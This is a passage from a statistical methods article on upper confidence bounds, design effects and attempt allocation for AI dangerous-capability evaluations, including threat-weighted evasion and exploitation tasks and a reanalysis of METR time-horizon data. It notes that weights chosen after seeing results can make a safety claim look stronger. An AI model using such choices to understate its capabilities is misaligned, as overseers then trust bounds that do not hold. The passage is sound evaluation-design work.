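Ward's example is a survey of visits to American doctors. None of 376 visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44 involved congestive heart failure, and the command gives an upper limit of 0.98%, the same as for 376 independent visits. In another small group from the same survey, where some visits involved the condition, 440 visits had an effective sample size of 119. If the design effect were the same in both groups, the upper limit for the men would be about 3.6%. Under the Center's rules, a statistician reviews such estimates before publication.

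For the 60 failures, this software would give a two-sided upper limit of 6.0%, whatever the weights and the number of tasks. Evaluators who use survey software should check how it handles zero successes.

Research on these intervals offers little guidance when no attempt succeeds, because it often excludes that case. *Coverage Properties of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2014) excluded samples with an estimate of zero because including them would have required "arbitrary fix-ups". *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) excluded samples with an estimated variance of zero. Among the remaining samples, every interval tested covered the true value too rarely when the data were clustered and the design effect came from a simple estimate of the variance.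 Coverage improved when the design effect was calculated from a single ρ assumed for the whole population. This supports using a model for ρ, although the study tested correlations only up to 0.25 and clusters of at most seven members.

### Claims about the population of tasks

For a population claim, the evaluator has to assume a value of ρ. The simplest method is to put that value into the combined design effect and compute the bound from the resulting effective sample size. With a ρ of 0.5, the bound is 28.8% if the heavy tasks have two attempts each and 23.6% if they have ten. The table shows how the bound changes with ρ.

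| Assumed ρ | Heavy tasks with 2 attempts | All tasks with 6 attempts | Heavy tasks with 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.30 | 25.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 0.50 | 28.8% | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| 0.77 | 33.6% | 31.5% | 31.4% |
| 1 | 37.4% | 37.4% | 37.4% |

The bound for the design with ten attempts at each heavy task rises from 17% to 31% over the range of correlations that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA. These correlations come from models that often succeeded, and they may be too high for a model that rarely does. If no task in the population has a success rate above c, ρ cannot exceed c, because the success rates don't have room to vary more. An evaluator who was sure that the model's success rate was below 20% on every task in the population could therefore use a ρ of 0.2, but that assumption is close to what the evaluation was meant to find out.

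A ρ measured for a stronger model on the same tasks is better evidence than one from another benchmark. But it still describes a different model, so the report should give the bound for several values of ρ.

### What the beta-binomial model adds

The beta-binomial model replaces the effective sample size with an actual probability of no success. It assumes that task success rates in the population follow a beta distribution with mean μ and correlation ρ. For a ρ of 0.5, the chance that n attempts at one task all fail has a simple form:

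(1 − μ)(1 − μ/2)(1 − μ/3) … (1 − μ/n)

Each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard, so the chance of success on the next attempt falls from μ to μ/2, then to μ/3, and so on. When μ is small, ten failures at one task provide about as much evidence as 2.93 independent failures (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10). The design effect gives only 1.82 independent failures. For ten equally weighted tasks with six attempts each, the model gives an upper bound of 11.8% on the population mean, and the shortcut gives 16.0%. The shortcut's upper bound on the population mean is therefore too high when tasks have equal weights and equal attempts.

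When tasks have threat weights, the upper bound depends mainly on whether evasion and exploitation tasks belong to the same population. If they do, all ten tasks provide evidence about the same mean, and the weights don't affect the bound. With ten attempts at each of five tasks and two at each of the other five, the bound is then 13.0%.

If evasion and exploitation have separate means, failures at exploitation are no evidence about evasion. The worst case then has a mean of zero for exploitation and the highest plausible mean for evasion, and the bound rises to 33.3% when the evasion tasks have two attempts each. This second assumption seems more natural, because an evaluator who gives evasion half of the weight as a distinct skill can't easily argue that failures at exploitation are as good evidence about evasion as failures at evasion itself.

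The bound also depends on the shape of the distribution of success rates across tasks. With ten attempts at each evasion task, the beta-binomial model with separate means gives a bound of 22.1%. Suppose instead that the AI model succeeds 82% of the time on 78% of evasion tasks and never on the other 22%. Its average success rate is then 63%, and ρ is again 0.5. Both tested tasks would be impossible for it 5% of the time, and more attempts at them would not show what it can do on other tasks. This shape is the least favourable for the given mean and correlation, and it raises the bound to 31.7%.

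An evaluator can also avoid assuming anything about ρ or the shape. The chance that every attempt at a task fails is at most the chance that the first one fails, which is 1 − μ, so counting each task as a single failed attempt always gives a valid bound. For ten equally weighted tasks from one population, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9%. If evasion and exploitation are separate populations, each with half the weight, it is 38.9%.

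| Method for a population claim | Heavy tasks with 2 attempts | Heavy tasks with 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial, one population, ρ = 0.5 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Combined design effect, ρ = 0.5 | 28.8% | 23.6% |
| Beta-binomial, separate populations, ρ = 0.5 | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| Separate populations, least favourable shape, ρ = 0.5 | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| Separate populations, any ρ and any shape | 38.9% | 38.9% |

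Although the combined design effect falls between the extremes, it is not a compromise between the assumptions. It accounts for the weights as a loss of precision, without specifying whether the two kinds of task share a mean. The last row is the easiest to defend for a safety claim that rests on two evasion tasks, and it shows how little two tasks can establish about a whole skill.

### Bayesian bounds and their priors

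A Bayesian analysis can allow for uncertainty about ρ instead of fixing it. Bowyer and colleagues tested one on simulated benchmarks whose questions came in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. They gave the average success rate a uniform prior and the cluster success rates a beta distribution, with an exponential prior with a mean of 1 on its concentration parameter d. The correlation ρ is 1/(1 + d), so the prior puts a 63% chance on a ρ above 0.5, which happens to suit AI evaluations fairly well.

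Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals with clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for such data, covered the true value too rarely in small samples. However, Bowyer and colleagues drew the simulated success rates from the same prior that they used in the analysis, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When they tested priors that didn't match, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the normal distribution and often did better, but that is a low standard for small samples. Coverage averaged over all results is also weak evidence of coverage when no attempt succeeds.

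If we apply their model to the 60 failures and treat the ten tasks as one population, the 95% upper bound on the mean is about 17%, compared with 13.0% when ρ is fixed at 0.5. All 60 attempts are more likely to fail when ρ is high, so the probability that ρ exceeds 0.5 rises from 63% to about 75%. That shift comes as much from the prior and the assumed beta shape as from the data, since the evaluation contains no direct evidence about how success rates vary.

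The prior for the success rate also matters more than usual. For 60 independent failures, a uniform prior gives an upper bound of 4.8%, almost the same as the exact bound. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more probability near 0 and 1 and gives 3.1%. Franco and colleagues found in 2018 that both priors work reasonably well for surveys, but this finding again excludes the samples that had no estimated variance.

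Priors that look neutral can have large effects when there are many tasks. Suppose the evaluator makes a fixed-suite claim and gives each task its own independent uniform prior. After two failures, the expected success rate at a task is still 25%. With two attempts at each evasion task, the expected weighted score after 60 failures is 20%. The 95% upper bound is about 33%, which is above the exact worst case of 26.4%. A hierarchical model that treats all ten tasks as similar would give a much lower figure, because the many failures at exploitation tasks would lower its estimates for evasion. Neither prior is wrong in itself, but the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results and explain why failures at one kind of task should count as evidence about the other.

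Whichever method the evaluator uses, the report should also give a bound for the heavily weighted tasks alone. With two attempts at each evasion task, it might read: "None of the 60 attempts succeeded. The 95% upper bound on the threat-weighted score for these ten tasks is 26.4%. The two evasion tasks had four attempts in total, so the 95% upper bound on their average success rate is 53%. For evasion tasks in general, the bound is 78% if we assume nothing about how their difficulty varies."

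## How should a fixed budget of attempts be divided among weighted tasks?

An evaluator with a budget of 60 attempts can divide them unequally among the ten tasks instead of making six at each. In the threat-weighted example, each evasion task counts four times as much as each exploitation task, so the evasion tasks seem to need more attempts. How many more depends on the purpose, because the division with the smallest standard error can give a poor upper bound if every attempt fails.

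### Minimising the variance

For a fixed suite, the variance of the weighted score is ΣW_i² p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i. One more attempt at task i reduces it by

W_i² p_i(1 − p_i) / [n_i(n_i + 1)]

At the best division, this reduction is about the same for every task, since otherwise the evaluator could gain by moving an attempt from one task to another. Treating n_i(n_i + 1) as n_i² and taking square roots gives

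n_i proportional to W_i × √(p_i(1 − p_i))

The square root is the standard deviation of a single attempt. Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper. Kadane (2005), in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, notes that others had found it earlier, the first in 1883.

Suppose the model succeeds at evasion 1% of the time and at exploitation 30% of the time. The standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.46, and this difference almost cancels the difference in weight. The formula gives 5.4 attempts to each evasion task and 6.2 to each exploitation task. If the success rates are reversed, it gives 24.7 to each evasion task and 1.3 to each exploitation task.

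These numbers need rounding, and ordinary rounding can miss the best whole-number division. *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (Wright, 2016) describes a method that always finds it. The evaluator starts with one attempt per task, or two if they also need to estimate the variance from the results. Each further attempt goes to the task where it reduces the variance most. Starting from one attempt per task, the method gives six attempts to every task in the first case, so the equal design was already the best. In the second case, it gives 26 to each evasion task and one to each exploitation task.

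### Minimising the bound when nothing succeeds

If every attempt fails, the upper bound on the weighted score depends mainly on the tasks with the most weight per attempt. The evaluator can prevent this by making n_i proportional to W_i, which gives every attempt the same weight, 1/N. The weighted score then equals the pooled rate, and its upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or 4.9% for 60 attempts, the same as if the tasks were unweighted.

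No other division of 60 attempts can give a tighter upper bound. A model with a 4.9% success rate on every task has a weighted score of 4.9% whatever the weights, and it fails all 60 attempts with 5% probability however the evaluator divides them. A valid upper bound must therefore be at least 4.9%.

In the example, this rule gives 15 attempts to each evasion task and 3.75 to each exploitation task. The nearest convenient division is 14 and 4, with a bound of 5.1%. The table compares this division with the two Neyman allocations. The last column assumes a ρ of 0.5.

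| Attempts at each evasion / exploitation task | Standard error if evasion is 1%, exploitation 30% | Standard error if evasion is 30%, exploitation 1% | Bound if nothing succeeds | Effective sample size, population claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 6 | 3.6 points | 6.7 points | 11.0% | 11.0 |
| 26 / 1 | 8.1 points | 3.6 points | 15.6% | 10.4 |
| 14 / 4 | 4.2 points | 4.4 points | 5.1% | 11.6 |

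Each Neyman allocation gives the lowest variance if the success rates it assumes are correct, but does badly if they are reversed. Dividing attempts in proportion to task weight requires no guess about success rates, and its variance is never far from the lowest. This division also minimises the largest possible variance, because p(1 − p) has the same maximum, 0.25, for every task.

Neyman allocation is riskiest when the evaluator expects the model to fail at the tasks that matter most. If the evaluator assumed a success rate of 0.1% on evasion and 30% on exploitation, each evasion task would get only about two attempts. That makes sense for estimating the score, because evasion would add almost nothing to it. But if all 60 attempts then failed, the bound would be 26.4%, and the evaluator would have assumed what the test was meant to establish. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions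 on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a similar conflict, in which Neyman allocation can result in rarely labelling the prompts that most limit the evidence for a decision.

For dangerous-capability evaluations, where a result without any success is a real possibility, attempts in proportion to weight therefore seem the better default.

### When attempts cost different amounts

An attempt at a long task may cost several times as much as one at a short task. If an attempt at task i costs c_i and the total cost is fixed, the smallest variance comes from

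n_i proportional to W_i × √(p_i(1 − p_i)) / √c_i

A task whose attempts cost four times as much gets half as many, other things being equal.

Cost has much less effect on which division gives the best bound. Making fewer attempts at an expensive, heavily weighted task raises its weight per attempt, and that task then determines the bound. Attempts should therefore stay almost exactly proportional to the weights, and a higher cost means fewer attempts overall.

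Suppose an evasion attempt uses four units of budget, an exploitation attempt uses one, and the evaluator has 96 units, enough for six attempts at every task. If all attempts have the same standard deviation, eight attempts at each evasion task and four at each exploitation task give the smallest variance, with a bound of 8.5%. Changing the split to nine and three uses the same budget and lowers the bound to 7.7%, while raising the standard error by only about 2%.

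Evaluators often don't know the costs in advance. Kadane faced this problem when planning an audit of a government database, where the relative costs were easy to guess but the estimate of the total could have been wrong by a factor of five. Kadane's solution was to plan the order of the observations instead of a fixed number for each group. Each new observation goes where it reduces the variance most per unit of cost, so whenever the budget runs out, the division is the best available for the money spent.

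The same idea works for the bound if each new attempt goes to the task with the most weight per valid attempt. This order keeps the attempts roughly proportional to the weights throughout, whereas an evaluator who finishes the tasks one by one may run out of attempts before the last of them. Following this order also assigns replacements for crashed runs to the tasks where they help most.

Kadane's method requires that the decision to stop not depend on the results, because stopping based on results can bias the score. A budget can break this condition without anyone noticing, for example when successful runs use more tokens than failed ones, so the money runs out sooner if the model does well.

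### When to add attempts and when to add tasks

When a claim is only about the tested tasks, giving more attempts to the heavily weighted tasks works well. With ρ at 0.5 and an average success rate of one half, allocating attempts in proportion to weight lowers the standard error from 5.7 to 4.6 points.

A claim about the population of tasks gains much less. Its effective sample size is

1 / ΣW_i²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n_i]

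More attempts shrink only the second term in the bracket, so the effective sample size can never exceed

1/(ρΣW_i²)

The effective sample size cannot exceed the effective number of tasks divided by ρ, which is 6.4/0.5 = 12.8 in the example. Dividing the 60 attempts in proportion to weight raises the effective sample size from 11.0 to 11.6. Doubling the attempts to 120, still divided in proportion to weight, would raise it only to 12.2.

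Adding one evasion task raises the effective sample size more than any number of extra attempts on the existing tasks. With the total kept at 60 attempts, a third evasion task sharing half of the weight with the other two would raise it to 15.2, while a ninth exploitation task would instead raise it only to 11.8. The next task should therefore test the skill with the most weight per task, and it has to be a new problem rather than a variant of an old one. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found that the score on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation across samples of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

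Building a task can cost far more than running it. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, calculate the best number of attempts per task when both costs count. In terms of ρ, their formula is

n = √[(1 − ρ)/ρ × (cost of a new task)/(cost of an attempt)]

When ρ is 0.5 and a new task costs the same as 36 attempts, six attempts per task are best. In a weighted suite where all tasks have the same costs and the same ρ, the number of tasks for each skill should be proportional to the skill's weight, so that every task counts equally.

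Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. For the median model, unlimited runs per problem could have narrowed the confidence interval for a population claim by only 14% compared with one run. They advise running two or three attempts per problem as a pilot and using the rest of the budget for new problems. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so its plan was to add questions before trying new wordings of the prompt.

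Some repetition is still necessary, because one attempt per task can't show how much of the score is luck. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a budget of 1,100 outputs on 880 coding tasks by running every task once and a random 220 a second time. They use the number of disagreements between the paired runs to bound how far the score could be from the result of running every task five times. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the resulting intervals were narrower on average than those from choosing runs at random, with a median reduction of 31%. A safety suite of ten tasks is too small to benefit much from this, and its heavily weighted tasks need more than two attempts.

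### Letting early results decide

Neyman allocation requires success rates that nobody knows beforehand. An adaptive design estimates them from early attempts and uses the estimates to allocate the later ones. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations should rest on a theory of capability, proposes a simple version. The evaluator runs every question a few times, then divides the remaining budget based on the standard deviation of each question's results.

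This fails for tasks where the model rarely succeeds, because if all the early attempts at a task fail, its estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns it no more attempts. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, tested such a rule on six models and 18 groups of benchmark questions, using 1,024 recorded responses per question. Even with settings chosen in hindsight, the rule reduced the variance by only 6% to 9% compared with equal attempts. Dividing the attempts with perfect knowledge of the success rates would have reduced it by about 60%.

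Shen and colleagues' method fits a beta-binomial model to the results of all tasks together, so a task with only failures keeps some estimated variance. It reduced the variance by 13% on average with a budget of eight attempts per task, and by 34% with 64. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead draws a plausible variance for every group from the range that the data allow before each observation, then samples the group where the reduction in variance would be largest. When Shen and colleagues adapted this method to pass/fail tasks, its average error was slightly larger than that of their own.

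A plain average of a task's attempts across both stages can be biased, just as it can when the evaluator uses early results to decide when to stop. Shen and colleagues avoid this bias by averaging each stage separately and combining the averages with a weight that they fix before the evaluation. This method requires at least one new attempt at every task in the second stage.

For the ten-task example, adaptive allocation is probably not worthwhile. With eight attempts per task, Shen and colleagues found that making slightly more attempts at every task gave about the same precision in less time, because the adaptive method had to wait for early results. Their method did slightly worse than equal attempts only for one model on one set of mathematics problems, where 96 of 100 tasks had success rates below 20% or above 80%. Suites of dangerous-capability tasks often have similarly extreme success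 rates. Cheng and colleagues also prove that when repeated runs always agree, choosing each run based on earlier results cannot make worst-case intervals shrink at a faster rate than under their design, which fixes every run beforehand.

An evaluator who does adapt should guarantee the heavily weighted tasks a minimum number of attempts. If each evasion task gets at least 12 attempts and every attempt fails, the upper bound on the average evasion success rate is at most 11.7%, wherever the other 36 attempts go. The evaluator can also wait for the first success before adapting. Until then, the attempts follow the weights, so 60 failures still give a bound of about 5%.

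Other methods use estimates from models other than the one being tested, so the evaluator can fix the allocation before testing. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, estimates each task's variance from 16 responses by each of four models. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a substitute model to decide which questions to label, which reduced squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. However, if an older model never succeeds at the evasion tasks in a safety evaluation, its results would lead the evaluator to allot those tasks almost no attempts, even though a newer model might succeed at them.

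An evaluator who wants to find a dangerous success, rather than estimate how often one occurs, can justify concentrating attempts much more heavily on some tasks. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, searched for harmful failures by an airline customer-service agent. They gave each of 70 scenarios an impact score from 1 to 5 before testing, then favoured scenarios with a high score and a high estimated chance of failure. In a replay of recorded trials, this method used 50 trials to find 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfect search could have found, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly. The success rate in such a search does not estimate the agent's usual success rate, because the search returns to scenarios that have already failed. An evaluator who wants both to find failures and to estimate their rate should search first and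 then make new attempts for the estimate.

### Fixing the weights and the allocation before testing

Choosing weights after seeing the results can make a safety claim look much stronger. After 60 failures in the equal design, the bound on the threat-weighted score is 11.0%. An evaluator who then decided that all tasks matter equally could report 4.9% without running any more attempts. Weights proportional to the attempts already made always give the lowest bound, however few attempts the important tasks received.

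A dated public plan makes such changes visible. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format for AI evaluations, asks whether developers stated the scope, the intended claims and the criteria for selecting tasks in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds that a plan can fix estimands and decision thresholds as well as statistical tests. It points out that registering reviews of published studies now has wide support because the analyst has so many choices, even though reanalysis costs almost nothing. It uses this comparison to answer the objection that AI experiments are too cheap for registration to mean much, since researchers can repeat them until they like the result.

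The plan is most convincing if it is set before the tested model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) used 14 existing models as a pilot, registered its datasets, settings and exclusion rules on March 25, 2026, and applied them to six models released later. Evaluators who test each new model on the same suite could routinely set the weights and the division of attempts before the next release.

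The plan for an adaptive design should state the rule for dividing the attempts, including the size of the first stage, the minimum number of attempts per task and the weight used to combine the stages. If a new threat assessment changes the task weights during testing, the evaluator can report the score and its bound under both the old and new weights.

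## How well do the formulas describe real AI evaluations?

METR's time-horizon data have both unequal attempts and unequal weights, so they provide a first check of the formulas against real results. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths.

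In an analysis from March 2026, METR describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, and reports that each model typically makes eight attempts per task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives six attempts per task and mentions frequent restarts because infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing. The public data fit six better than eight. The release for the current suite contains 24,008 runs, and Zhao found 20 models in it with two or more valid runs on at least 193 tasks each, so those models cannot have averaged more than about 6.2 runs per task.

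### Attempts and family weights

METR applies its weights to each task's observed success rate, so a task with four valid attempts gets the same weight as a task with eight if their families are the same size. The method resembles the equal-task average in this respect, and how much unequal attempts increase the variance depends on ρ.

METR's results suggest a high ρ. METR reports that, of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. With six to eight attempts per task and an average success rate of one half, that implies a ρ between about 0.6 and 0.8.

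Suppose that ρ is 0.7 and that a tenth of the tasks have only four valid attempts, while the rest have eight. The variance of an equal-task average would be 0.5% higher than with eight attempts at every task. Even a single attempt at every task would raise it by only 36%. Lost runs therefore reduce METR's precision only slightly, although they could bias the results if crashes are related to outcomes.

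*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and weighted each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, to reduce the influence of large families. A family of 16 tasks has four times the total weight of a family with one task. It would have 16 times the weight if all tasks counted equally, and the same weight if all families counted equally.

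With families of 1 to 20 tasks, the largest task weight is at most √20 = 4.5 times the smallest, so the Kish weighting effect cannot exceed 1.67. But that formula treats tasks as independent. Suppose instead that the observed success rates of two tasks in the same family have a correlation of φ. For a family with m tasks, the most precise weights are then

W_i proportional to 1 / [1 + (m − 1)φ]

METR weights each task by 1/√m, where m is the number of tasks in its family. The most precise weight equals 1/√m when φ, the correlation between tasks in the same family, is 1/(√m + 1), which is 0.33 for a family of four and 0.20 for a family of 16. METR's weights are therefore close to the most precise ones if tasks in the same family are moderately correlated.

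The table shows the effect for an invented suite of about the same size, with 60 families of one task, 15 of six and five of 16. Each number in the table is how many independent, equally weighted tasks would give the same precision.

| Correlation within families, φ | Equal weight per task | METR's weights | Equal weight per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 170 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 94 | 124 | 97 |
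| 0.5 | 50 | 88 | 90 |
| 1 | 28 | 59 | 80 |

METR's weights increase the variance by 35% in the first row, exactly as 1 + CV² predicts, but reduce it by 24% in the second. An analyst who knew only the weights would report a loss of precision in both cases.

### What moves a time horizon

When METR dropped the family weights, time horizons changed by less than 10%. The choice of tasks mattered far more, with confidence intervals that often extend a factor of two in both directions. For example, when METR left out the public tasks, which make up 15% of the total, the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. METR traced this decrease mainly to RE-Bench, a group of only five research engineering tasks.

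Threat-relevance weights may not have as small an effect as the family weights, because they can be much more unequal and may fall mostly on the hardest tasks.

A time horizon also comes from a fitted curve rather than a weighted average. A task's influence depends on its length as well as its weight, and a success can even lower the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because the curve would have become steeper. The design effects for averages are therefore only a rough guide to the precision of a time horizon.

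Comparisons between models are more precise than the individual horizons because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts the estimates for all models in the same direction. They estimated that time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Relative to the estimate, that interval is much narrower than the one for any single model's horizon.

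### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. The procedure draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts within each chosen task. It then recalculates the weights and refits the curve. METR repeated this 10,000 times in the original paper, and the spread of the results gives the interval.

A bootstrap that resamples task families needs neither ρ nor the Kish weighting effect. If tasks in a family give similar results, drawing that family twice or not at all moves the estimate a lot, so the interval widens. Heavily weighted tasks and tasks with few attempts also widen the interval without a separate correction.

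However, resampling at every level counts some of the variation twice, because the observed task success rates already include random variation from the attempts. In the balanced ten-task example, resampling only the tasks gives a variance that is 10% too small on average, since ten tasks vary less around their own mean than around the population mean. Resampling the attempts as well makes the variance about 2% too large. The underestimate from having few tasks nearly cancels the double counting in this example, but it almost disappears with 80 families, so METR's intervals are probably slightly too wide.

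### How often repeated runs agree

Resampling attempts changes nothing when all attempts at a task had the same result, which is usually the case in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one model on one task were unanimous. If runs were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on the task's length, the expected share would be about 60%.

The expected share is high because the suite's tasks range from a few seconds to more than 20 hours, so most are either very easy or nearly impossible for a given model. The extra 23 percentage points show that tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. For comparison, six independent attempts with a success rate of one half would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. In the ten-task example, with a ρ of 0.5 and beta-distributed success rates, the figure would be 45%.

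METR tried a beta-binomial version of its model, with the correlation between runs fixed at 0.1 after allowing for task length. GPT-5's results suggest that value is far too low. Eight attempts at a task are equivalent to 4.7 independent attempts if the correlation is 0.1, but to only 1.4 if it is 0.7.

Nguyen and Fithian estimate the correlation from the data instead. Their beta-binomial model gives less weight per run to model–task pairs with many runs. At a correlation of 0.7, eight runs get only about 15% more weight than two, whereas they would get four times as much if runs were assumed independent. Their correlation is what remains after allowing for how hard each task is for AI models in general, so it should be lower than the ρ of a design effect.

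To compare models of the success curve, they used three sets of weights: equal weight per task, equal weight per family, and METR's square-root weights. In all three, they divided a task's weight by its number of runs so that tasks with more runs didn't count more. Their two proposed models scored better than the baseline on all 12 combinations of weights and scoring rules, so the choice of weights didn't affect which model looked best. This comparison doesn't show whether a design effect would have predicted the precision correctly.

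### When the weights change a conclusion

The weights made more difference in Zhao's reanalysis of the same data. Zhao estimated 1/k. Under several assumptions, 1/k is below 1 if an agent's risk of failure per minute rises during a task. In the newer release, the 95% interval was entirely below 1 for nine of the ten frontier models with weights based on the square root of family size, but for only six with equal weights. In the older release, it was entirely below 1 for all five frontier models under both sets of weights.

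These counts don't show whether the estimates moved or the intervals widened. Wider intervals are a likely reason, because equal weights give more influence to large families, whose correlated tasks reduce precision. Either way, reweighting that moves most time horizons by less than 10% can still change whether a borderline result is significant.

The choice of tasks mattered more here, too. When Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, none of the ten intervals was entirely below 1. The result also depends on Zhao's condition about selection by number of runs.

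Zhao also tested the assumption, used in the fixed-suite standard errors, that attempts at a task are independent given its success rate. Runs that start together could violate it by sharing a server fault. Zhao grouped runs into batches by start time and compared how often two runs both succeeded within a batch and across batches. The extra correlation within batches was −0.04 in the newer release and 0.01 in the older one, with 95% intervals extending up to 0.09 and 0.12.

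That is mildly reassuring, but the test was weak. In simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation only 5% to 13% of the time. With six attempts in one batch, a correlation that size would multiply the variance of a task's observed success rate by 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, making fixed-suite standard errors 22% larger than the usual formula gives.

### Predicting the spread in advance

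Qiu tested the design effect more directly in November 2026 by predicting how much scores would vary and then measuring the variation on separate data. Qiu's clusters are groups of related problems rather than repeated attempts at one task, but the formula is the same.

The first benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, has school mathematics problems generated from templates. The second, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. In pilot data, ρ was 0.74 for problems from the same template and only 0.037 for tasks from the same repository. Qiu then kept the number of problems fixed, at 100 and 40 respectively, and drew them from fewer and fewer templates or repositories. The table compares the standard deviation of the score with that of an evaluation whose problems were not concentrated in this way.

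| Sources in the evaluation | Predicted ratio, ignoring finite pools | Predicted ratio, allowing for finite pools | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 templates | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 20 templates | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 10 templates | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| 8 repositories | 1.24 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 repositories | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 2 repositories | 1.56 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| 1 repository | 1.56 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

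For ten templates, the usual formula gives √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77, well below the measured 3.52. The reason is the evaluation used for comparison. It drew 100 different templates from a limited pool, including 30 of the 40 available at one difficulty level, so chance had little left to decide. Drawing t of T sources without replacement multiplies the variance from the choice of sources by

1 − t/T

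With this correction, the prediction is 3.49. Without it, the predictions were 13% to 21% too low on GSM-Symbolic and 25% to 35% too high on SWE-bench. Only ten repositories had enough tasks to choose from, so with eight repositories the uncorrected formula would even have predicted a loss of precision where there was a small gain.

The same factor applies to claims about a fixed suite and claims about a wider population of tasks. If an evaluator tests every task in the pool, t = T and the choice of tasks adds no variance, as in a fixed-suite claim. If ten tasks represent an unlimited population, the factor is 1 and the ordinary design effect applies.

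Qiu's interval tests used that ordinary design effect. With ten templates, the standard error calculated as if all 100 problems were independent was about 3.4 percentage points. Multiplying it by 2.77 gives 9.4 points, close to the measured standard deviation of 9.2. This correction raised the coverage of 95% intervals, the share of held-out draws in which they contained the true score, from 54% to 93%. On SWE-bench with one repository, coverage rose from 83% to about 94%.

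The correction failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. With ten templates, the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. Pilot estimates of ρ for this measure ranged from 0 to 0.61, depending on which questions the pilot included. A design effect that works for the average success rate may therefore not work for pass@16, which matters because evaluators of dangerous capabilities often care whether a model can succeed even once.

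A small pilot is risky even for the average. With nine pilot questions, about the size of the ten-task example, errors in the predicted ratio ranged from −26% to +11%. Qiu also warns against using one model's ρ to plan another model's evaluation. Across the SWE-bench submissions, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, and results from earlier submissions predicted the spread well only when the new submission was typical.

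A good prediction doesn't explain why results are correlated, either. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty. The formula predicted a ratio of 3.14, and the measured ratio was 2.87. Drawing whole groups changed the mix of subjects and difficulty levels from one evaluation to the next, even though the problems within each group had no common source. When Qiu held the mix constant, intervals that treated the problems as independent worked well.

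Within each benchmark, all problems had the same number of attempts, and each concentrated evaluation used the same number of problems from every source. Qiu's results therefore support the clustering formula but don't test the formulas for unequal attempts or threat weights.

### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator who has no pilot can estimate the effect of clustering from the evaluation itself. Miller recommended clustered standard errors for this in 2024. The method adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each cluster before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. For the pooled rate, apart from a tiny correction, it gives

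estimated variance = Σ n_i²(r_i − r)² / N²

where r_i is the observed success rate at task i and r is the pooled rate. The formula handles unequal attempts and requires no value for ρ.

Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the naive ones on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. The ratio was 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Squaring the MGSM ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem.

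For a weighted score R, the corresponding estimate is

estimated variance = Σ W_i²(r_i − R)²

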